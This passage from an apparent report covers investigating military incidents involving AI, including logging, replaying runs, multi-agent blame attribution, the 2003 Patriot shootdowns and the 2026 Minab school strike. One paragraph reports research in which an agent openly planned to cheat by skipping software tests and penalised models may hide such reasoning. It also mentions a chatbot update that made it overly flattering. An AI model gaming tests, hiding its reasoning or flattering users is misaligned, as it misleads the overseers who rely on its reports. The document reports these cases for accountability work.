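Vendors' retention periods can be even shorter. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which the vendor stored nothing. A military might well prefer such an agreement for secrecy, but it would then have to keep the complete log itself.

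The study recommends a default retention period that developers extend if an investigation becomes necessary, with longer periods for uses in which incidents are more likely or more severe. A military could apply this by keeping records of routine flights for a few months and records of every flight with a weapon release for ten years. If five drones release weapons each day, and each produces 8.3 gigabytes of logs and 11 gigabytes of uncompressed video, ten years of records come to about 350 terabytes, which fits on eighteen large hard disks, not counting backups.

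Once someone reports possible harm, nobody should be able to delete the relevant records. A software lock that the unit under investigation cannot remove can enforce this more reliably than the block that failed to preserve the Dutch mortar shells in Mali.

Deleting old data does not have to break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* makes the encrypted contents of old records unrecoverable but keeps their codes and the outcome of each decision. Investigators can still verify the chain and see that a decision took place, but they can no longer read its details.

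### What existing rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is the most concrete of the main rules, although it does not apply to military use. It requires high-risk civilian systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), the logs should let regulators check that a system operated as intended and met its obligations. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

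Article 12 sets additional requirements for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Software that matches images against a target profile performs a similar task, but its errors have worse consequences. A defence ministry could adopt this list as a minimum, but would have to add the model version, the scores, the settings and what the display showed.

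In 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted "traceable" as one of its ethical principles for AI. It means that the people involved should understand the technology, and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. The principle covers how engineers built a system more fully than it covers what the system did on a particular day, so a vendor could document its training data thoroughly and still deliver a weapon that keeps no flight records.

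*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Investigators would struggle to establish whether anyone exercised that judgment without a record of what the system displayed and what people approved. The directive therefore implies a need for a log, but it does not specify which fields the log must contain.

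Britain's JSP 936, a defence ministry directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, assigns responsibility for AI to senior officers and covers risk and assurance over a system's life. It too is a governance policy, not a technical standard for recorders.

Civilian law has a similar gap. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) finds that regulators require decisions to be traceable but don't prescribe a data format. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) points out that car software already has to meet detailed traceability requirements, while AI agents in drones and other robots have no equivalent. It predicts that the first common requirement will come only after an incident forces it. Militaries could act sooner by specifying the record fields and retention period in their purchase contracts.

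### Logs as a tool for monitoring soldiers

Commanders could use logs of how long officers look at each target, and what they decide, to rank staff by speed or to question those who reject many proposals. Officers who know this may approve more strikes to avoid attention, which would make the system more dangerous. This objection to logging is stronger than a general complaint about privacy, because recording rejections could make officers reject fewer proposals.

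Removing names from the records offers little protection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* mentions research on attacks that re-identify people in data that organisations have tried to anonymise. In a command post with four officers on duty, the shift roster is enough to identify them. Accountability investigators also need to know who approved a strike, so the military cannot discard the names entirely.

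Controlling access works better. The unit's commanders could receive totals, such as the share of proposals that the whole team rejected, while individual records stayed encrypted until someone opened a formal inquiry. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every record its own key, so an investigator who needs three records out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. They concede that this protection fails if someone compels the key holder to hand over the key for a whole batch. A body outside the unit should therefore hold the keys, and the system should log each use.

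The military should also limit what it records about people. An eye tracker could show whether an officer had looked at a warning, but it would be far more intrusive than a record of what was on the screen. The screen record shows whether the officer could have seen the warning, and investigators can ask in an interview whether the officer noticed it.

Logs can also protect soldiers. While the *Vincennes* was tracking Flight 655, one officer told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The ship's tapes held computer data but not speech, so the account of that warning rests on memory. A time-stamped record would better protect an officer who objects to a strike today, especially if the commander later denies hearing the objection.

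## Reconstructing the event and finding its causes

A log records what a system did, but investigators still have to work out why. They reconstruct the event from the records, test explanations on the system, and then examine the decisions of the people around it. The order matters because a careless early step, such as restarting a drone or letting the vendor install an update, can destroy evidence needed later.

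### The protocol, worked on one drone

In Kwik's hypothetical case, drones misclassify people wearing a traditional clothing pattern when it is seen from one angle. After a death, investigators would first preserve the system's current state. The unit would ground every drone running the same software or, if the commander could not spare them, set aside the one that fired. Nobody would install updates, and technicians would switch off any function that overwrites old records. They would copy the drone's working memory before cutting the power, then the logs and databases, then the model's weights, and finally the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose roughly this order but concede that current tools can rarely recover the processor's memory unless someone set up recording beforehand.

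Technicians then make two copies of everything and check that each copy's hash matches the original's. One copy goes to a body outside the unit, engineers work on the other, and nobody touches the original. The model's hash should also match that of the version in the launch record. If it doesn't, either someone has changed the model since the strike or the launch record is wrong.

Investigators then combine all the logs into one timeline. Suppose the drone's log records the weapon release at 14:03:12, and the radio network's log records it at 14:03:15. Investigators move the drone's entries forward by three seconds, then check the correction against another shared event, such as take-off, because clocks can drift in flight. A warning in the radio network's log at 14:03:13, which had seemed to come one second after the release, now comes two seconds before it. The timeline should also mark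 gaps and any entries based only on someone's memory.

Engineers can now replay the event by running the recorded video through the same version of the model, with the same settings and, if possible, on the same type of processor. If the software again labels the victim a fighter, a one-off hardware failure becomes unlikely, and the cause probably lies in the model, its settings or its inputs. If the software doesn't repeat the error, the replay setup may differ from the original in some way, or the fault may be intermittent.

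To find the cause, engineers start from the fatal scene and vary one factor at a time. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Clothing | Camera angle | Misclassifications in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional pattern | As in the strike | 400 |
| Plain | As in the strike | 2 |
| Traditional pattern | Different | 1 |
| Plain | Different | 1 |

Changing either factor makes the error almost disappear, so the fault needs both. An engineer who started from the harmless scene in the last row and added each factor separately would have found nothing. Developers can also miss combined effects. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes an OpenAI update in April 2025 that made a chatbot overly flattering. The company later wrote that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together.

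Editing the clothing in the video can leave traces that the model reacts to, so engineers should also film volunteers from an unarmed drone. They may also find that a higher confidence threshold would have prevented the strike. That is worth reporting as a quick safeguard, but it doesn't explain why the model confused the pattern with a fighter's clothing.

Investigators then compare these results with the test records. If the testers saw the error, the inquiry has to find out who knew of it. If they never filmed the pattern from that angle, the test plan had a gap. If they tested it from that angle and the model passed, the model or the conditions must have changed since.

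Investigators wait until then to examine organisational causes, such as why nobody planned for that angle and why the platoons didn't hear about each other's incidents. If they started with these, they could spend months investigating a reporting channel before learning that the drone had a damaged lens.

### How little one clean replay proves

Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 runs. A single replay then has a 99.9 per cent chance of coming out clean although the fault is there. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in `n` independent runs is:

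`P = 1 - (1 - 0.001)^n`

| Runs | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If a fault occurs in one run in 1,000, engineers need 2,995 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Dividing three by the fault rate gives a close estimate, in this case 3,000. Dividing three by the number of fault-free runs gives an approximate upper limit on the fault rate. After 100 such runs, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. At that rate, a fleet that classifies 50 people a day would still average more than one error a day.

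The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a frozen model always gives the same output for the same frames, running them 3,000 times gives no more information than running them once. Engineers need 3,000 different but realistic scenes, with the light, distance and movement varying as they do in the field. A military can film some scenes and simulate others, though simulated scenes may leave out the detail that caused the error.

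Tests need far fewer runs under conditions in which the fault is common. In the drone example, the pattern and the angle together produced an error in 40 per cent of runs. If engineers retrained the model but the error rate stayed the same, the model would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing six independent runs under those conditions. Six passes would not show that the fault is gone, because ruling out a remaining rate of one in 1,000 would again take about 3,000 runs.

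### Why outputs differ between runs

A replay can differ from the original run even if investigators have the right model version, sampling settings and seed. For example, the model may query a database that has changed since the accident.

Even the arithmetic can vary, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. When a server processes several requests together, it may add numbers in a different order than when it processes one alone. The difference rarely matters, but it can change which of two nearly equal options a language model picks, and the model may then continue with a different sentence. In *Audita*, a paper on assigning responsibility among AI agents, Du and Chen (2026) therefore ran their replays one at a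 time on an otherwise idle server.

Investigators may be unable to replay a run exactly if the model is hosted. They can still repeat the run many times and report how often the error occurred, with a margin of uncertainty. This is weaker evidence than an exact replay, so the report should state which of the two the finding rests on.

### A model's account of its own output

If investigators ask a language model why it recommended a target, its answer is weak evidence. The model generates new text in response, normally without any record of the calculations behind the earlier output, so it can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the recommendation.

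A reasoning trace is somewhat better because the model wrote it before the output. But training can make traces less reliable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about how to cheat on their tasks, which could lead the models to hide the behaviour. In one case from the same research, an agent's trace openly set out a plan to cheat by skipping software tests.

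An explanation is therefore useful as a hypothesis to test. If it attributes the model's recommendation of a building to a report of armed men inside, engineers can remove the report and run the model again. If the model still recommends the building, the report was probably not needed.

### What each level of access allows

The tests that investigators can run depend on their access, as with the financial firm's AI assistant. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish full (white-box) access to the model's weights and training data, partial (grey-box) access to the logs, instructions and databases around it, and black-box access to inputs and outputs only. In practice, access is often incomplete, and an army may be able to run its copy of a model but not inspect its internals.

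| Access | What investigators could do in the drone case | Contract terms that would secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Search the training images for the pattern and the angle, compare the weights with an earlier version, and retrain the model with the missing images | The vendor deposits the weights, code and training data of every fielded version with a third party |
| Partial | Replay the video on a sealed copy, vary the scene, and check the settings and logs | The military receives a working copy of every version and notice before each update |
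| None | Probe a similar drone from outside, or build a substitute model from known inputs and outputs | None for an outsider, who depends on what the state or the vendor agrees to disclose |

Even with full access, investigators may not find the cause. Engineers can estimate which training examples influenced an output, or look for hidden triggers that someone planted in the model. In large models these methods are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indications rather than automatic proof. Investigators should also consider that the model may have caused harm while working as its developers built it, without any attack.

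A more basic weakness of a substitute model is that it may match the original on ordinary scenes but differ on the rare one that led to the death. It may also imitate the wrong version. In the financial firm's case, the provider has already updated the assistant's model by the time the regulator examines it.

The three investigations of that assistant differ in how firmly they establish their conclusions. The provider concludes with high confidence that the bad advice came from corrupted training examples. The firm concludes with medium confidence that a suspicious document in its database could not have produced the behaviour alone. The regulator can show only that the advice was systematically harmful. The firm's final report gives a separate confidence level for each claim. A military report could do the same, stating for example that the misclassification is certain but that its origin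 in the training data is only probable.

The evidence that best explains a failure is often the evidence that lasts longest, but the vendor holds it. No standard procedure exists for making the vendor disclose it, so the contract is especially important. Besides the terms in the table, the contract should require the vendor to stop updates as soon as the military reports an accident, and to certify which version was running. Subcontractors must have the same duties, because a vendor may build its product on another company's model and have no right to share the weights. Vendors will object that these terms expose trade secrets. A sealed deposit that is opened only for a formal inquiry would address much of that concern, though it would raise the price.

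Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tested their workflow on real investigations. The steps are in a sensible order, but nobody knows how often they would lead to a cause.

### Looking past the last operator

A replay can show that the software misread a scene and that an officer approved the result. Two methods from safety engineering help investigators explain what made both errors possible.

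The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the aviation industry uses, sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. In the drone case, a platoon leader who kept flying after a suspicious death might have committed an unsafe act. Fatigue would be a precondition, a company commander's failure to pass on the report would be unsafe supervision, and the lack of a shared reporting channel would be an organisational influence. Because every inquiry uses the same categories, a military can count how often each recurs.

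Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a different method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), which treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators gather the basic facts and then map who or what was supposed to keep the system safe. For the drones, the map would include the software, the platoon leader, headquarters, the test office and the vendor. For each, investigators ask what it was supposed to prevent, what information it had, and why its behaviour seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, and recommend changes.

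HFACS is easier to apply and makes accidents comparable, but it starts from human acts, so its categories don't easily fit a faulty model or a crew that followed every rule. CAST can represent both because it puts software and people on the same map. It takes more time and judgement, though, and two teams might draw different maps. For an accident involving AI, investigators could use CAST to find the causes, then add HFACS codes so that others can compare the case.

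### Dividing causation among several agents

Reconstructing an accident and finding its causes is harder when several AI agents work together. One might detect vehicles, another rank them and a third assign a drone, while a fourth is supposed to stop unsafe plans. If the drone attacks a bus and the agents came from different vendors, each vendor can blame the others.

Du and Chen built Audita to deal with such cases. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. After an accident, the software discards commands whose effects never reached the harm. It then looks for the smallest set of messages, including missing ones such as a stop order that nobody sent, that would have averted the harm if they had been different. The degree of responsibility is:

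`ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)`

Here `|X|` is the number of messages in that set, and `|W|` is the number of other messages that the analysis must hold fixed. If one command alone made the difference, its author scores 1. If two agents each sent a command that would have been enough to cause the attack, both messages have to change, and each agent scores 1/2. To confirm the result, Audita replays the event with the messages changed. A separate check determines whether an agent broke a duty, so an agent can be a cause without being at fault.

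In their first experiment, Du and Chen had AI agents solve school mathematics problems. A planner divided up each problem, three solvers worked on it, another agent combined their answers, and another checked the result. The researchers planted faults in three sets of 480 cases and measured each method's error as the distance between its responsibility scores and the correct ones. A language model that read the log and picked the agent at fault had an error of 0.589. A method based on Shapley values, which assigns credit by averaging over combinations of agents, had an error of 0.223. Audita's error was 0.170 when it could see the correct answers to the problems and 0.159 when it could not.

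The second experiment used more than 1,000 simulated incidents, with structures based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita's error was zero. It blamed nobody in the 300 accidents that had no culprit. The language-model judges named someone every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. An inquiry that gives its logs to a chatbot and asks who was responsible therefore runs a serious risk of finding a culprit where there is none.

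Du and Chen scored Audita against answers calculated with the same theory of causation that it applies, so a perfect score shows only that the software applies the theory correctly, not that a court or a military board would agree with it. The result also depends on which duties the agents had. Changing only the standard of duty reversed the finding of fault in 69.8 per cent of cases.

Audita can work with repeated, inexact replays, but it loses its advantage when the event cannot be rerun. On 184 recorded failures that could not be rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, less often than any of the language-model judges. Military investigators would face this problem because they cannot replay a commander's decision. They could test what the software would have done after a different order, but they would have to estimate what order a better-informed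 officer would have given.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. It is an autonomous weapon system because in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, though it follows programmed rules and contains no AI in the modern sense. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, killing three people. Hawley (2007), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the US units carried out 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

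The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. An electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF) got no reply, and the crew fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, lists eight contributory factors and finds that the crew followed the rules of engagement.

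On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) recounts that a ballistic missile appeared on the screen and the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order in effect gave them permission to fire.

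The Tornado's descent matched the criteria Patriot used to classify anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based those criteria on the many types available worldwide, but the British board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The software worked as designed, so a replay would have reproduced the error every time without revealing a malfunction. Investigators had to ask whether the design suited the war.

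The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that the crew didn't know about, and that a reply in Mode 4, which is encrypted, would have prevented the shootdown. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor because they made the accident more likely. But if the fault had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, the codes would have made no difference.

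The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The board also criticised the links between air-defence systems. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reported that in the F/A-18 case an early-warning aircraft was tracking the jets as friendly while Patriot listed them as unknown.

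**Crew training.** The British board considered the Patriot crew fully trained, but only for generic threats, not for Iraqi ones or false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted a wider problem. For 12 years, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised the training as "rote drills".

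**Trust in automation.** A crew may know how to check a track but see no reason to do it. According to Hawley, Patriot's culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but training and procedures did not cover this. More practice on the same drills would not have helped, because crews needed to know when the system was likely to be wrong.

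People can also put too much trust in the equipment meant to catch such errors. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Super Hornet fighters and hit one. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and a data link were working. The link had been down for about three hours that evening. Task & Purpose reported that the inquiry blamed the captain for the decision to fire, but also found that action at several levels could have prevented it.

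CAST suits the F/A-18 case especially well. The standby rule was a new safeguard, and the tactical director's order was reasonable for someone who did not expect "ready" to lead to a launch. The danger came from combining the rule with the automatic mode. A board using HFACS might classify the order as an unsafe act, and if it stopped there, it would miss the danger that commanders had created by accident. The Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

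Audita's formula would do little to rank the causes of the Tornado's loss. If narrower criteria, a working IFF or a short delay would each have saved the aircraft, the corresponding causes all score 1. To decide which to fix first, investigators would need to know which cause was most likely to recur and how quickly someone could fix each one.

Testing might have missed the danger because shootdowns were rare relative to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, so by the rule of three, testers would have needed about 61,500 realistic simulated sorties for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. This is a rough guide, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly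 aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors could lead to a death.

### What the Patriot inquiries could not settle

The British board had the wreckage and the flight recorder but could not prove why the Tornado's IFF failed to reply. It ruled out outside damage and a mistake by the navigator. It considered a power failure most likely, and found that the cockpit might not display some failures of this kind. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before engine start, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission, so the fault could have begun at almost any point after the test.

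The British and US accounts also differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*, a US military news story, reports that Central Command officials blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's faulty transponder, the device that answers IFF challenges. In Britain, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Both accounts accept that the IFF failed. Someone who read only the American account might conclude that repairing British aircraft would solve the problem, but that would leave the broad classification rules in use.

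The biggest open question about the F/A-18 is what Patriot's radar detected. Hawley's 2017 account describes a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. No ballistic missile existed, so when the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for one, it found the jet. But CNA and Hawley's 2007 study both say that Patriot misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. Better classification rules might prevent that error, while a false track would call for work on interference and on how the interceptor chooses its target.

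MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reported a hypothesis from Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, that neighbouring batteries had picked up each other's radar signals and created false targets. Raytheon, the manufacturer, declined to be interviewed, and the Army and Central Command would not add to their official reports. Complete recordings of the raw radar signals could help decide between the explanations, because a false track should appear separately from the jet's own echo.

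The public cannot settle the matter, partly because the Army's inquiry reports and the full Defense Science Board report are classified, and partly because evidence is missing. The board's members had worked on the classified version, but they still wrote in the public summary that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

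## The inquiry into the Minab school strike

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 26 November 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still published no findings almost nine months after the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. After the Patriot shootdowns, the public at least received summaries. Most of what outsiders know about the US inquiry into the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials, often through news outlets that repeat one another. A United Nations mission has published its own findings, but it had no published US report to draw on.

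### The strike and the dead

The US and Israeli war against Iran began on Saturday, 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran. The Associated Press (AP) pieced together the morning's events in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40. Staff at the school in Minab, far to the south-east, decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. One father collected his 10-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

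The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a short article in a partisan outlet, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. The AP could not verify that number. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, according to The New York Times (2026).

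The building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Iran fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images examined by the newspaper show that the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, but that did not make the school a military target. Boys and girls attended in separate rooms, though many reports describe it as a girls' school.

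Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The highest comes from Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, which cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults killed. According to the AP, state media gave 168 as the total, so CNN may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died, and US senators were still using that figure in July.

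Later counts are lower and more detailed. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, spent months checking public information and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Crust News reports the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The UN mission also counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). A total close to 156 or 157 therefore has the best support. Rescuers could not recognise many of the remains they found, which may explain why the early figures varied so much.

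### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google took part at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main vendor. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, documents and other data on one map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, the headquarters that later ran the war with Iran, drew on 179 data sources.

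Computer-vision models search the images for possible targets and mark each with a yellow box, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

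Palantir also connected Maven to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which can summarise documents, answer analysts' questions and look for patterns in thousands of detections. According to Defense One (2026), Claude is only one part of the larger system.

Accounts differ on this software's role in choosing targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. CSIS says only that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Minab inquiry has to establish whether the software proposed the target, only helped to strike it, or did neither.

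The school was probably on a target list before anyone used Maven. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was a fixed site, and the US has compiled lists of such sites over decades. However, CSIS lists target management and the planning of deliberate strikes among Maven's basic functions, so an entry made years earlier could still have passed through the software before approval.

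### How the school stayed a target

People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The agency had coded the school building as a military target.

According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the database at the centre of US targeting dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

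One of these gaps reportedly mattered in Minab. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the naval site seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. Staff later reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the entry. A US official gave the AP a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before but that the people who developed targets did not know.

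More seriously, CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The claim rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not published evidence for it or explained what the warnings looked like.

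The analyst's note identified the school, but apparently nobody who approved the strike saw it. The warnings reached commanders, but press accounts describe them only as warnings about old data. Even if both reports are correct, they do not show that anyone knowingly attacked a school. But they make it hard to call the strike a genuine accident in Kwik's sense, because commanders know that buildings change use.

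Several other checks should have caught the error. If DIA data are old, officers are supposed to verify the target with recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. According to Albergotti, reviewers also recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. US doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, which tests the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command did it. The Pentagon also keeps lists of protected sites such as schools, but a former official said that staff cuts had stopped updates to them.

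The US military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. That case makes it plausible that old data and misplaced trust between agencies were enough to cause the Minab strike, but it does not show that AI played no part.

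### The dispute over AI's part

Many people suspected from the start that AI was involved. The strike came days after a public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how extensively the military was using AI in Iran.

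On 11 March, The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Officials said that the error was probably a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. They added that the findings were preliminary and that they did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the information.

Albergotti's article for the news site Semafor followed on 18 March. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the analysts who build target lists. He argued that AI might even have prevented the strike, because software that compares satellite images can pick out new walls and entrances, and that a simple internet search would have found the school. Reviewers who noticed something odd would normally have requested an image comparison, but the experts he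 interviewed did not know whether anyone had.

In September, Bloomberg published a different account. According to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several failures, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and its headline makes a stronger claim than its summary. A Ukrainian account, Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), names Maven as the system involved. O'Connor's November article also mentions overreliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, and attributes this to US officials quoted in several media reports.

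These accounts contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. In March, officials were discussing whether software had mistaken the school for a military site, while the September report concerned whether people had relied on software for work they should have done themselves. Maven could have processed an old entry as its engineers intended, while officers wrongly assumed that any target on its screen had passed the necessary checks. In that case, the AI would not have malfunctioned, but the military's use of it would still have contributed to the deaths. The strike would then meet the broad test of AI involvement but not the narrow one.

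Bloomberg's September account is stronger than Semafor's on overreliance, because its sources were apparently closer to the inquiry and spoke six months later, when investigators had had time to interview the people involved. But the published summaries do not explain what the officers relied on Maven to do. "Overreliance" could mean that they trusted a recommendation, skipped a search for new images, or approved more targets than they could check, and each of these would require a different correction.

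Officials also had reasons to slant their answers. Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, so the Pentagon had a motive to clear AI of blame. The Pentagon also had a motive to blame Claude, because it was in a dispute with Anthropic, but the officials quoted in March did not do so.

AI could also have contributed by increasing the pace of strikes. If US forces could have struck only about 100 targets on the first day without Maven, as CSIS's tenfold estimate implies, planners might have left a minor naval compound for later or checked it more carefully. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. This explanation fits the reported facts, but confirming it would require evidence of where the compound ranked on the target list and how long reviewers spent on it. President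 Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, so the site might have been among the first 100 targets anyway.

### The course of the Pentagon inquiry

Within a week of the strike, analysts completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the routine check of whether an attack hit and damaged its intended target. According to Cohen, the results indicated that the United States was responsible. On 7 March, Trump nevertheless told reporters that Iran was responsible. The New York Times, not the Pentagon, made the preliminary finding of US responsibility public on 11 March, eleven days after the strike.

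The Pentagon announced a formal investigation that month and assigned it to a general officer from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The report went back to Admiral Brad Cooper's Central Command, which had ordered the investigation, just as the Kunduz hospital report had gone back to the command that ordered it. Central Command officers had created the coordinates, and if CNN is right about the warnings, investigators also had to examine the conduct of senior commanders.

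The general submitted an initial report in April, and Central Command kept it. In May, Cooper called the investigation complex and promised to publish the findings, according to Crust News. In late June, Hegseth said the Pentagon would release them "when the appropriate time is right".

On 13 July, 25 Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) set a deadline of 20 July for the complete, unredacted investigation, an unclassified version for the public, a plan of corrective action, and a briefing. It said that senior department leaders were reviewing the report, while according to other accounts the report was delayed at Central Command. Both could be true if the report needed approval at several levels. The report had not been published when the deadline passed.

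Three days after the letter, Cohen reported that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the battle damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Central Command almost always orders this stage after a noteworthy strike, and three sources called the omission unprecedented. One of them said that leaders were in "damage control" and remembered what had happened a year earlier, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had destroyed Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director later lost his job.

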